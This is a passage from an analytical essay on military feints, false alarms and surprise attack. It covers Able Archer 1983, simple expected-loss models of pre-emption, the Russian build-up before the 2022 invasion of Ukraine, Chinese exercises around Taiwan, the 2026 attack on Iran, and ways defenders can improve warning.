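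From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps from conventional war to the use of nuclear weapons. No armies moved, but that year's exercise included new message formats and periods of radio silence, and planners had at one point wanted senior political leaders to take part. According to Gordievsky, Moscow told its stations on the night of 8 November that American bases had gone on alert, which was untrue, and suggested that the alert might be connected with the start of a surprise attack.

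The most detailed official argument that the danger was real is a 1990 report, released in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence. The board described unusual measures the Soviets took during the exercise. Air units in East Germany and Poland went to higher readiness, helicopters carried nuclear warheads from storage to combat units, and the air force suspended most flying, which kept more aircraft available. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It criticised American intelligence for deciding in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really fear an attack and that their talk of war was mostly propaganda.

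Fischer also thinks the fear was real. He stresses the combination of the American probes, the memory of Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and the new Pershing II missiles, which NATO was about to deploy in West Germany. Soviet officials believed the missiles could reach Moscow within minutes and destroy the leadership before it could give orders. American officials replied that the missiles lacked the range, but Soviet planners could not safely rely on that claim.

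Simon Miles, a historian who searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, argued in 2020 that the crisis is largely a myth. In the records he found, Warsaw Pact intelligence services followed Able Archer as a familiar yearly exercise. RYaN was still an unfinished bureaucratic project in 1983. He found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack that November or considered striking first. He thinks later writers relied too much on Gordievsky and mistook Soviet propaganda against the Pershing missiles for panic.

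The two sides disagree partly because they looked at different evidence. The board relied on what American intelligence saw Soviet forces do, and Miles relied mainly on what Soviet and allied officials wrote. An air force can move warheads as a precaution even when its intelligence service thinks an exercise is probably harmless. Miles has strong evidence against the claim that Moscow nearly launched a war. He has weaker evidence that nobody was afraid, because he couldn't see most of the records of the Politburo and the General Staff, where fear would have mattered most. Minutes from that week in November could decide the question.

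Even the board's evidence shows only that the Soviet government made preparations, not that it decided to attack. Moscow may also have had a reliable source inside NATO. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had told his controllers that NATO was not preparing to attack. He had an interest in presenting his spying as a service to peace, but such a report would have given Moscow evidence of NATO's intentions, which satellites and lists of lit windows could not provide.

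Doubting an alarm can be valuable, as a false alarm earlier that autumn shows. On 26 September, Soviet warning satellites reported five missiles flying from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction. A defender may lose a battle by discounting a true alarm, but believing a false alarm of this kind could start a nuclear war.

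### Ignoring, preparing or striking first

In the earlier calculations, the defender could either prepare or not. The Israelis in 1967 had a third choice, to attack. Let p again be the probability of attack, but let L now be the whole loss that an attack would inflict on an unprepared defender. A defender who ignores the alarm loses pL on average.

Readiness costs c, but an attack would still do some damage to a ready defender. Call that damage l. The average cost of making ready is then

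c + pl.

Striking first costs w, whether or not the alarm was true. This includes the attacker's casualties, the other side's retaliation and the diplomatic price of having started a war, perhaps against a neighbour that was only exercising. Striking first is therefore cheaper than making ready when w is less than c + pl, or

p > (w − c)/l.

The table compares two defenders when c is 2 and w is 15. Being ready would reduce each defender's loss in an attack by 40. They differ only in how much damage they would still suffer.

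| Cheapest choice | Ready defender still loses 20 (L = 60) | Ready defender still loses 60 (L = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | p below 5% | p below 5% |
| Make ready | p from 5% to 65% | p from 5% to about 22% |
| Strike first | p above 65% | p above about 22% |

If the same feint convinces both defenders that there is a 30 percent chance of attack, they respond differently. For the defender in the middle column, making ready costs 8 on average and striking first costs 15, so it calls up its reserves. For the other, making ready costs 20, so it attacks. An army could feint against the less vulnerable defender for years, conclude that the method was safe, and then start a war by trying it on the more vulnerable one.

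Readiness is a useful middle course only if it prevents enough damage. In the right-hand case, if it would prevent a loss of less than about 9, it never has the lowest expected loss at any probability. The defender would ignore every alarm until p reached about 22 percent and then attack, without first mobilising as a precaution. A feinting government that planned to back off once it saw its neighbour's reserves move would get no such warning.

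The formula also uses the same p whether or not the defender makes ready. In practice, readiness often lowers p, because an attacker counting on surprise may call off the attack when it sees the reserves arrive. If readiness would deter three attackers in four, the average loss from making ready falls to c + pl/4, and the more vulnerable defender should strike first only when p is above 87 percent. A government that trusts its readiness to deter an attack can therefore wait through very frightening alarms.

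The longer a defender expects to stay ready, the more reason it has to strike first. Suppose c, the burden of staying ready, is 2 a week and the defender expects the crisis to last three more weeks. The total burden is then 6, and the more vulnerable defender's threshold for striking first falls from 22 to 15 percent, even without new evidence that an attack is coming. Repeated call-ups that make a tired defender less likely to mobilise can, for the same reason, make it more likely to attack. Gao Jiong's plan to exhaust Chen with alerts at its border carried this risk, though Chen was probably too weak to strike first.

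The Sinai crises fit this account, though nobody can put real numbers on them. Israel was in greater immediate danger in February 1960 than in 1967, with only a few dozen tanks facing an Egyptian army. But it also had almost no means of striking first, so w was very high. By 1967 it had a fully mobilised army, an expensive call-up with no end in sight and a rehearsed plan to destroy Egypt's aircraft on their runways. The mobilisation had begun as a precaution, but it made attacking a better choice than waiting.

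In 1983 the Soviet Union would have suffered enormous losses if it had struck first, because enough American submarines would have survived to destroy it in return. If a defender loses 900 by striking first and 1,000 if it is attacked while ready, and c is still 2, pre-emption makes sense only when the attack is about 90 percent certain. This may be the best reason to think the danger that November was smaller than the size of the weapons suggests. It is less reassuring if leaders come to believe that striking first could spare them most of the retaliation.

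### When each side fears the other's fear

A government that feints knows it isn't about to attack, so it may see its target's mobilisation as a threat in its own right, as the British authorities did in 1916. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in 1960 as "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

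Such fears can feed on each other without leading to an attack. Suppose two governments each start out seeing a 10 percent chance that the other will attack. Each then notices that the other is afraid and adds half of the other's estimate to its own original 10 percent. Both estimates rise to 15 percent, then to 17.5 percent, and level off at 20 percent. If each government is as vulnerable as the defender in the right-hand column, both stay just below the 22 percent at which they would strike.

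If each instead adds 60 percent of the other's estimate, the figures go from 10 to 16, then 19.6 and then 21.8 percent, which is over the threshold. They rise this far even though nothing has happened in the outside world and neither government wants a war. The less vulnerable defender would not reach its threshold of 65 percent, because the estimates would level off at 25. Schelling likewise stressed the importance of whether each side's weapons could survive a first strike. A government whose forces would survive can wait and see, and its opponent, knowing this, has less reason to fear it.

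How much one side frightens the other depends partly on how visibly it responds. In 1960 Ben-Gurion strengthened the border without speeches, so Nasser could withdraw and call it a victory. Similarly, in November 1983 Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed that Soviet air units were on alert and advised his commander not to raise the American alert. The advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because Perroots did not know how worried Moscow might be. If he had known, he might have recommended precautions that would have looked to Soviet officers like the attack they were watching for.

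Responding quietly weakens deterrence. If the Egyptians had meant to attack in 1960, Israel's small, unannounced reinforcement would have done less to deter them than a general mobilisation, and a response that the other side never notices cannot deter it at all. The safest measures, such as moving aircraft into shelters, protect a defender's forces without helping it to attack. Calling up an armoured division helps with both defence and attack, so the other side has to guess its purpose.

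### Which alarms are most likely to provoke?

A sudden change in behaviour is more likely to provoke an attack than a large force that the target has seen before. Israel's analysts could explain the Egyptian divisions in Sinai, because they remembered a similar deployment in 1960, but they could not explain the closure of the straits. The features of Able Archer that could have worried Soviet observers were the new ones. A conditioner therefore has a second reason to increase its exercises in small steps, as China has done around Taiwan. No single step is likely to alarm the target enough to make it strike.

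To invade, the attacker must eventually take a larger step. A target that recognises the change suddenly loses its innocent explanation for the attacker's behaviour, and may have little time to look for another.

A deliberate alarm is more likely to provoke an attack when forces are useful only to the side that shoots first. Aircraft in the open are the classic example, because they can destroy the enemy's aircraft but can't survive an attack. When both sides depend on such forces, each has more to lose by waiting and more to gain by striking. An army that feints with tanks while leaving its aircraft unprotected lowers its neighbour's w while raising p. Dispersing the aircraft before the feint would be safer, but the neighbour may see that as another sign that the attack is real.

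If Israel had too little warning to bring up its reserves, calling them up would prevent little of the damage. Israel would then lose the middle choice and have to either trust its regular troops or strike with its air force. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Elazar asked to strike first. Golda Meir refused, mainly because she feared losing American support if Israel appeared to have started the war. For her, w was too high even though p was close to 1.

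Missiles that arrive in minutes leave no time for a call-up and little time to check a report. Petrov had to decide whether the warning was real while the alarm was still sounding. Governments can gain time by telling each other about exercises in advance, which also makes departures from the announced plan easier to recognise.

A target that already fears an attack needs less new evidence to decide to strike. Suppose a military movement is five times as likely when the neighbour is about to attack as when it is only exercising. A government that had put the chance of attack at 2 percent should raise its estimate to about 9 percent, while one that started at 10 percent should raise it to about 36 percent. If both are as vulnerable as the defender in the right-hand column, the first government will prepare and the second will attack, even though both reasoned correctly from the same observation.

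This makes it risky to generalise from a feint that worked. The American pilots who turned away from the Soviet border in 1981 faced leaders who had begun to expect the worst, and each flight made those leaders more nervous. Habituation and careful counting both tend to make a defender calmer as harmless alarms accumulate. But a defender may also count the alarms as evidence of hostility, because a friendly neighbour would have no reason to keep flying bombers at its border. It could then grow more confident that any single flight is harmless and still become more afraid of war.

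Each additional feint also adds to the risk that the target will strike first. Suppose that risk is 1 percent per feint, and the attacker would lose 100 if the target struck. Over ten feints, the chance of a strike is nearly 10 percent and the expected loss is about 9.6, which would cancel almost all of the gain of 10 from a surprise attack in the mobilisation game. If the target really were relaxing, the risk would shrink each round, so most of it would fall in the early rounds, when the attacker knows least about how the target will react.

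## Can repeated exercises still hide an attack under constant surveillance?

Satellite companies now sell photographs of military bases to anyone who can pay, so outsiders can see an army gather at a border and count its tanks. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and before Israel and the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, the public could see pictures of the forces involved, yet each defender was still partly unready when the attack came.

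### Russia and Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

In late March 2021 Russia began moving troops towards Ukraine and into Crimea, which it had seized from Ukraine in 2014. By mid-April Western governments counted about 100,000 of them. President Joe Biden called Vladimir Putin and proposed a summit. On 22 April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declared the exercise over and ordered the troops back to base. Many soldiers went home, but one army left its heavy weapons at a training ground near Voronezh, supposedly for an exercise in the autumn. In May American officials estimated that about 80,000 troops were still near the border.

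Nobody has published Russian orders that explain the spring build-up. It may have been a threat, a test of how fast units could deploy, or an early step towards an invasion. Whatever its purpose, everyone watching had seen a huge deployment end without a new war.

The build-up resumed in the autumn. In early December American officials said Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in the new year. In January Russian units travelled from as far away as the Pacific coast to Belarus, north of Kyiv, for an exercise due to end on 20 February. On 15 February the Russian defence ministry announced that some units were returning to base and released film of tanks on railway wagons.

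Egypt had announced a similar partial demobilisation two days before it attacked Israel in 1973. In 2022, however, outsiders could check Russia's announcement. Within about a day American officials said that Russia had added up to 7,000 troops, and commercial satellite pictures showed field hospitals and a new pontoon bridge in Belarus. Belarus extended the exercise on 20 February, and Russia invaded Ukraine four days later.

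American and Ukrainian leaders drew different conclusions from much the same troop counts. On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters that he saw no greater danger than the year before. His defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told parliament that the Russian force was comparable in size to that of the previous spring. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

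According to later press accounts, the Americans had obtained details of the Russian war plan that no satellite could provide, and they shared their conclusions with Kyiv more freely than the intelligence behind them. Ukrainian ministers therefore had to take those conclusions on trust.

The Ukrainians also reasonably objected that even the highest American estimate, 190,000 troops, looked too small to occupy a country of about 40 million people. French intelligence reasoned similarly. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that his services had expected conquering Ukraine to bring Russia such heavy losses that it would choose another option. Putin invaded anyway, and Russia did suffer heavy losses. Like Israel's "Concept" in 1973, the belief that Russia would not attempt a conquest could have produced the same mistake without any earlier false alarm.

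Zelensky later told The Washington Post that if he had warned the public openly, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month from October 2021. If that was his reasoning at the time, his calm reflected the economic cost of readiness as well as his view of how likely war was. But he was answering critics who said he should have warned people, so his explanation isn't a reliable record of what he believed in January.

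Ukraine took smaller precautions first, moving aircraft and air-defence units to new positions shortly before the invasion but not ordering a general mobilisation until the day itself. Its commanders had expected the main attack in the east. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found in a 2022 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, that Russian troops outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one north of Kyiv. So the place and scale of the attack surprised Ukraine more than the attack itself.

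The false alarm of 2021 made it easier to argue in January 2022 that an invasion was unlikely. Newspapers then named 16 February as a likely invasion date, and when it passed quietly, sceptics had a second false alarm to cite. But Ukraine also had other reasons for doubt. Russia's secrecy hurt its own forces as well. Many soldiers thought they were on exercise until they crossed the border, and they went into battle badly prepared, in a campaign that failed to take Kyiv.

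### China's exercises around Taiwan

China claims self-governing Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), fired missiles and held exercises in six zones around it. More large exercises followed in April and August 2023, May and October 2024, and April and December 2025. The Takshashila Institution's *Sounding the Bugle* traces those up to October 2024 to political events that angered Beijing, including two stopovers by Taiwanese leaders in the United States and two speeches by President Lai Ching-te.

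Chinese aircraft also fly near Taiwan on most days. Many enter its air defence identification zone, an area beyond its airspace where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. Ben Lewis, who founded a project that tracks these flights, told TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* that the flights give the PLA good cover for a sustained presence and make it harder to say what preparation for a blockade or invasion would look like.

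Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, made the same point in February 2025. Taipei Times quoted him saying that "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning", and that this was close to being true every day. According to Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says*, he said that the PLA's summer exercise had grown from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, when it also included 150 naval vessels. Paparo was asking for more weapons in the same speech, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. But a 42-fold increase in three years would change what analysts consider a normal summer, whatever China intended.

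Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, found that Chinese activity near Taiwan rose over 2025 as a whole but levelled off after May. They suggest that China may have made a temporary adjustment, or that purges of senior officers and more distant operations limited what the PLA could do.

In early November 2026 China massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels across the western Pacific without announcing an exercise. A senior Taiwanese security official gave that figure anonymously to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried as *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). Joseph Wu, head of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map with the same figure. The official said the ships had simulated attacks on foreign militaries and on cities, including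 Taiwan's, and that the deployment was bigger than the named exercise of December 2025. By 13 November about 70 vessels remained inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks this was more likely several overlapping operations than one exercise.

Someone who watched only the area around Taiwan could have missed most of the activity. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan detected an average of 7.67 Chinese naval vessels a day near the island in November, and never more than 12. Taiwan also counted 294 flights by Chinese military aircraft, the highest monthly total of 2026 but 27 percent lower than in November 2025. The previous ten months had averaged 226 flights with a standard deviation of about 39, so November was less than two standard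 deviations above the average and would not have triggered a detector that applied the common three-standard-deviation rule to monthly flights.

Unannounced deployments late in the year are also becoming familiar. The Washington Times (2024) reported that defence sources worried a large Chinese operation in December 2024 might be the first stage of an attack, because China had said nothing about it. A year later, Stratfor's *China* (2025) described another unannounced build-up, of about 100 vessels and aircraft. By November 2026, analysts had seen two such deployments at that time of year pass without an attack.

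### Is Taiwan reacting less?

Some surveys suggest that people in Taiwan have become harder to frighten. Taipei Times (2022) reported a January 2022 poll in which 35.4 percent feared war within twelve months, nearly 15 percentage points fewer than a year earlier, although Chinese flights had more than doubled. Brookings asked the same questions in 2021 and October 2023 and found only a modest rise in worry despite the huge exercises in between. Chung reported a March 2024 poll in which half of respondents disagreed with the defence minister's warning about the risk of war.

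Low worry about China is not necessarily fatigue from repeated exercises, because many people in Taiwan rarely thought about the threat before the big exercises began. Jamestown Foundation's *Despite Threats, New Survey Data Reveals Few in Taiwan Pay Much Attention* found in mid-2022 that only 11.56 percent of people thought about China every other day or more often.

A large change in the exercises can still alarm the public. Taipei Times (2022) reported that after the August 2022 exercises, 80.8 percent of respondents said Beijing was hostile to Taiwan's government, and perceptions of hostility reached a 20-year high. The share willing to resist an invasion fell from nearly 80 percent to just above 60, but soon recovered. By the May 2024 exercise, DigiTimes noted no significant disruption to financial markets or public life.

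In a master's thesis covering 873 days, *China's Warplane Incursions, Media Framing, and Hawk–Dove Sentiment in Taiwan*, Chen (2025) found that the flights affected public sentiment only through news coverage. When coverage rose by 1 percent, hawkish sentiment online rose by 0.50 percent and dovish sentiment by 0.35 percent. If that is right, the public could react less merely because editors had stopped putting the flights on the front page. A *Taipei Times* editorial (2026) described society as caught between alertness and fatigue but "not completely numb".

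Habituation matters more in the armed forces than among civilians, because the armed forces decide whether to disperse aircraft. In 2020 Taiwan spent about 9 percent of its defence budget on sending fighters to meet Chinese aircraft. The following March its defence ministry said it no longer sent fighters every time and instead tracked many of the flights with ground-based missile units. That is a weaker response, but it looks more like a reasoned decision to save money than habituation.

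In other respects the pressure has made Taiwan more vigilant. Its government responded to the growing threat by lengthening compulsory military service from four months to a year, starting in 2024. During the December 2025 exercise, its coast guard sent 14 ships to shadow 14 Chinese ones, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. In June 2026, *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) described a week-long exercise in moving quickly to a wartime footing. Officials justified it by saying that constant Chinese operations would leave them less time to respond.

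None of this proves that Taiwan would respond promptly to a real attack. Israel also strengthened its army in the spring of 1973 and still mobilised too late in October. The most useful evidence would be how long Taiwanese units take to reach their positions after each Chinese exercise begins, and whether that time is growing, but no such figures seem to be public.

### Conditioning, rehearsal, coercion or exhaustion?

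Analysts explain the exercises in at least four ways. China may want to dull Taiwan's response, practise for a war, frighten Taiwan and its friends into concessions, or wear out Taiwan's forces. It could want all four, but each purpose should produce different evidence.

| Main purpose | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Chinese planners measure Taiwan's response and repeat whatever weakens it | China keeps adding new features that alarm Taiwan |
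| Rehearsal | Units practise harder tasks each time, even out of public view | Units repeat easy manoeuvres for the cameras |
| Coercion | Exercises follow political disputes and ease after concessions | Exercises keep to a schedule whatever Taiwan does |
| Exhaustion | China picks the times and routes that are most expensive to answer | Flights continue to grow after Taiwan stops answering each one |

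There is good evidence that the exercises are rehearsals for an invasion. Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, found that the December 2025 exercise was about as large as earlier ones but included more of the tasks an invasion would require. According to a satellite analysis reported in The Maritime Executive's *China's Naval Drills Show Growing Focus on Capturing Taiwan* (2026), landing exercises the previous autumn matched the conditions near Taiwan's shore and the distances involved. Exercises meant only to intimidate would not need to match these details.

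The dates of the named exercises point to coercion, and the pattern of flights in November 2026 may as well. By Connell's count, China sent an average of only four aircraft a day during the week it hosted the Asia-Pacific summit, and none on the day Taiwan held local elections. Beijing seems to adjust the pressure to suit its politics. The official who spoke to Reuters thought the silence was itself a form of coercion, and compared China to a robber who lets a bank teller see the gun in his pocket without setting off the alarm.

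The University of Navarra's *The Permanent Fog* (2026) argues that China wants a blockade to seem so ordinary that the world stops noticing, while constant interceptions use up Taiwan's aircraft and pilots. The interceptions do wear down Taiwan's forces, but exhausting Taiwan is unlikely to be the main purpose. Chinese flights kept increasing for years after Taiwan stopped sending fighters to meet each one. China also spends heavily on its exercises, about $15 billion in the western Pacific in 2023 by the Taiwanese military's estimate.

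Beijing says its exercises are lawful and routine. *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026), an editorial in the state-run *Global Times*, argues that the PLA alone decides when to exercise and whether to announce it, and that its presence deters Taiwanese independence. The editorial adds that years of named exercises had let Taiwan's government settle into a familiar way of managing public opinion, and that China is now moving to a constant presence. This suggests that people in Beijing notice how Taiwan adapts. It doesn't show that they want Taiwan to relax, because the editorial's promise of "severe punishment" is meant to alarm Taiwan.

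Conditioning has the least direct support of the four. It would also be the easiest to miss, since the evidence would be in Chinese planning papers. Outsiders can test for it by watching what China does when Taiwan shrugs off an exercise. China would make the next one more frightening if it wanted concessions, but carry on as before if it wanted Taiwan to lower its guard. So far it has added coast guard patrols, landing drills and a carrier group, which looks more like an attempt to win concessions, though a planner trying to condition Taiwan might add the same things in small steps.

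Oriana Skylar Mastro, a scholar of the Chinese military, argued in *China's Huge Exercises Around Taiwan Were a Rehearsal, Not a Signal* (2022) that an exercise can hide an attack even if China holds it purely for training. If the PLA regularly simulates blockades and landings, she wrote, outsiders will find it harder to recognise when it is preparing for a real one.

### Iran, February 2026

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran, after politicians and newspapers had openly discussed the possibility for months. About 200 Israeli aircraft struck some 500 targets in the opening hours, and the first strikes were aimed at Iran's senior leaders. In Ynet's *How Israel pulled off a second surprise against Iran*, Israeli officials said Iran had expected an attack at night. They called the surprise tactical rather than strategic, meaning that Iran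 knew a war might come but was wrong about when.

The Israelis worked to hide the timing of their attack. Ministers who knew the plan had orders not to stock the emergency command centres with food before the weekend. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) reports that generals kept their cars out of their usual spaces at headquarters. American fighter jets sat in the open in southern Israel to draw attention while Israeli aircraft prepared at a base in the north.

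A security official told Ynet that all the conduct of recent weeks had been "designed to mislead them", though officials tend to make such claims after a success. The officials described hiding preparations and drawing attention to the wrong airfield, but this was not conditioning, because they did not say they had staged earlier alarms to make Iran relax. Iran also still expected an attack, so it had not concluded that the threats were empty.

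The real attack of June 2025 may have led Iran to expect another one at night. If the Iranians took more care at night for that reason, a true alarm misled them rather than a false one.

Quiet nights could still have made Iran's leaders less cautious. An official who has spent a tense night waiting for bombs may assume at sunrise that the danger has passed, as British commanders did on the day of the Channel breakout in 1942. Iran's records might show whether its leaders took fewer precautions as the weeks passed. Without those records, a mistake about timing explains the surprise well enough.

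Even a government that was certain of war would find it hard to stay ready for so long. Suppose Iran's leaders had known that an attack would come within 60 days, with each day equally likely. The chance of an attack on the first day would be one in 60, or less than 2 percent. If full readiness was justified only once the daily chance reached 5 percent, as in the earlier example, they would wait until 20 days were left. In reality, nobody gave them a final date. But an easy precaution, such as not meeting in the usual places, would have been worth taking much earlier, so gathering in a predictable place looks like a mistake however uncertain the date was.

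### What the pictures leave out

Satellites are good at detecting military preparations that take weeks, and China would need many of these to invade Taiwan. Mastro expects them to include moving fuel, munitions and medical supplies to the coast opposite the island. The Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, November 25, 2025* (2025) describes commercial images of civilian cargo ships unloading vehicles straight onto a beach during Chinese exercises. Somebody would probably notice if China gathered and loaded hundreds of such ships.

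A blockade would give less warning than an invasion because it needs a much smaller force. In the December 2025 exercise, by the University of Navarra's count, 14 warships and 15 coast guard vessels operated around Taiwan, and airlines cancelled or rerouted about 941 flights. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that the coast guard had practised boarding and seizing ships in the days before. China could begin a blockade by keeping its ships in place at the end of a similar exercise, and for the first day or two surveillance images might look the same as they did during the exercise.

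Someone also has to interpret the images in time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revealed from Space* describes a five-week Chinese air exercise in late 2025 that involved about 200 aircraft at eight bases. J. Michael Dahm, a retired naval intelligence officer, found it in commercial images and presented his findings the following February, which would have been far too late to warn of an attack.

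Interpreters can also identify the aircraft correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Shortly before the attack on Iran, MizarVision, a Chinese company that publishes satellite images, reported that American fighters in the region were all in position. According to Ynet, the company saw no sign of large-scale activity and suggested that if Israel struck first, it would probably do so alone. *China & Taiwan Update, September 18, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that other Chinese companies sold Iran analysis of such images. Iran did not work out the hour of the attack, whatever it received before the war.

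Photographs can't show whether leaders have decided to attack, and leaders may not make the final decision until their forces have been in place for weeks. Israel's security cabinet approved the attack on Iran early on a Saturday morning, hours before the first bombs fell. A spy could have accurately reported on Friday that ministers had not yet approved it.

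## How can a defender keep responding at a cost it can bear?

A defender that cannot know what the other side's leaders have decided will keep facing alarms that mostly prove false. It can make its response cheaper, look for better evidence, improve its alarms or make its defences harder to predict. It can also agree on rules with its neighbour that make false alarms less dangerous. All of these options have drawbacks, and some interfere with each other.

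### A cheaper first step

If a defender can only mobilise fully or do nothing, a few false alarms may lead it to do nothing. Graded readiness divides the response into steps and starts with the cheapest, which might be cancelling leave and dispersing aircraft. In the earlier examples, a full call-up cost 1 and prevented a loss of 20, while a cheap precaution cost 0.1 and prevented a loss of 5.

Once the defender has taken that first step, the full call-up costs another 0.9 and prevents another 15, so the threshold for calling up the reserves rises from 5 to 6 percent. If the defender initially estimates that one alarm in ten is an attack, and lowers that estimate with each false alarm, it stops calling up its reserves after seven false alarms but keeps taking the first step until it has seen 40. If a neighbour attacks after twenty feints, the defender will therefore still have dispersed its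 aircraft.

The higher threshold can also be dangerous. Leaders who have taken a limited precaution have less reason to take a larger one, and they will wait too long if they overestimate what the limited one achieves, as Israel's leaders did after the high alert of 5 October 1973.

A first step can also let a defender wait for better evidence. In 1973 Israel had about ten hours between Ashraf Marwan's warning and the attack, while its plans assumed 24 to 48 hours of warning. If earlier preparations had let Israel call up even part of its reserves within ten hours, waiting for that warning would have been much less risky.

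A defender can make some first steps automatic. For example, a rule might disperse the air force whenever more than a set number of troops gather within 100 kilometres of the border. Conditioning gives officials an innocent explanation for the troops, but the rule applies regardless of why they are there. It also protects officials' reputations. The Texas officials who hesitated before Hurricane Alicia were afraid of being wrong twice, but officials who follow a rule have not made a wrong prediction if no attack comes.

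The neighbour can exploit the rule, though. Ukraine's nationwide alerts for MiG-31K flights are close to automatic, so Russia can trigger them with little effort. An automatic response is safe from such exploitation only if it burdens the defender less than triggering it burdens the neighbour, or so little that the defender doesn't mind.

Alert levels can also lose their meaning. In 2002 the United States introduced a five-level, colour-coded scale of terrorist threat, and in nine years the national level never fell to either of the lowest two. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that carry an expiry date. Somebody has to justify keeping an alert in force past that date, so it is less likely to become normal.

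### Signs that are expensive to fake

Tanks at a border look much the same before an exercise as before an invasion, so the defender needs signs of things that an invading army requires and an army on exercise would rather do without. Blood is one example. Donated red cells keep for only about six weeks, and a government that sends them to the front for a bluff will probably waste them. Calling up reserves and moving large stocks of fuel forward are also signs, because they take people from their jobs and tie up trains and trucks.

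Even a good indicator is little use if the people who must act on it don't believe it is there. In late January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine, but a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it.

The sign is useful even though a determined neighbour can pay for the blood and still stand down, because it makes each feint more expensive. In the earlier calculation, where the defender matched its response to the record, a campaign of feints stopped being worthwhile once each mobilisation cost the neighbour more than 0.625. If troops alone cost 0.1, the campaign is worthwhile, but it stops being so if a convincing feint also needs blood, fuel and reservists that bring the cost to 0.7.

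But a defender that waits for expensive preparations is exposed to an attacker that strikes without them. A government that expects to win in three days may not stock its field hospitals for three months. Expensive preparations also tend to come late, because the attacker doesn't want to pay for them longer than it must. It therefore makes sense for the defender to take cheap precautions when it sees cheap preparations, and to call up reserves only when it sees expensive ones.

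The defender also has to know how often a sign appears in peacetime. In the early 1980s the KGB watched for unusual blood drives, which are a useful sign only to someone who knows how many drives are normal.

The same test applies to stand-downs. The longer the neighbour would need to return, the more the defender can relax. The heavy weapons that Russia left near Voronezh in 2021 mattered more than the soldiers who went home, because soldiers can return much faster than they can move such weapons again. By that standard, Egypt's announcement in October 1973 that it was releasing a seventh of its reservists should have counted for very little.

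### Several independent sensors

The physicist R. V. Jones drew on his wartime work in British scientific intelligence for *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a talk he gave at the CIA in 1993. He compared an intelligence service to a head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. A deceiver tries to block some of these channels and send false signals through the others. Jones therefore recommended opening as many channels as possible, because the deceiver may overlook one, and making each more sophisticated, because a fake may then not match the real signal closely enough. The fakes also have to agree with each other, which gets harder with every added channel.

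A second sensor would help the warning staff in the original example, who flagged 90 percent of the 10 dangerous troop movements and 10 percent of the 990 harmless ones. Suppose the sensor is as accurate as the staff and its errors are unrelated to theirs. About 8 of the dangerous movements (0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent) and about 10 of the harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent) will be flagged by both. When they agree, the alarm is true nearly half the time, compared with one time in twelve for the staff alone. Mobilising only when they agree costs 18 and prevents losses of 162, a net gain of 144. That is twice the gain from mobilising on every alarm the staff raise, although the defender misses about two attacks instead of one.

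A second warning channel adds little unless its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Two satellites that count the same tanks will produce the same false alarm during an exercise. Conditioning uses real troops, so every sensor that detects troops will register them. A better second channel would monitor something else, such as supply contracts or the orders that officers receive.

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, combined different kinds of sensors to solve a simpler problem, detecting vehicles hidden around the corner at a blind junction. Their system listens for an engine and checks whether a camera can see a vehicle where the sound comes from. If the camera sees none, the system infers that a vehicle is hidden around the corner. In recordings from real junctions, it warned of vehicles an average of 1.7 seconds before they came into view. It detected as many vehicles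 as an earlier acoustic system, with 42 percent fewer false alarms.

The method treats a missing sighting as evidence, but gives it less weight when the camera is dirty. A defender could reason the same way about field hospitals. Seeing none suggests an exercise only if the defender would have seen them had they been there. Xu and Sankar also point out that heavy rain can spoil both the images and the sound at once, by dirtying the lens and drowning out the engine. No driver in their recordings was trying to fool the system, whereas an invading army would be.

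More sensors mean more work for the people who read them. Jones thought that continuous watching tires the watchman, and gave this as the reason the British missed the German ships leaving Brest in 1942. He also warned that when too many people do the same job, each may leave raising the alarm to someone else.

Allies can also be an independent check if they see the evidence and not just the conclusion. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff suspected that the V-1 flying bomb was a German hoax to divert the Allies from Normandy. They promised to help Britain if an expert of their choice could examine everything. By Jones's account, the physicist H. P. Robertson was convinced within an hour. Ukrainian ministers did not get such access in early 2022. Full access puts sources at risk, but their work is wasted if the recipient doesn't believe the warning.

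### Alarms that people will answer
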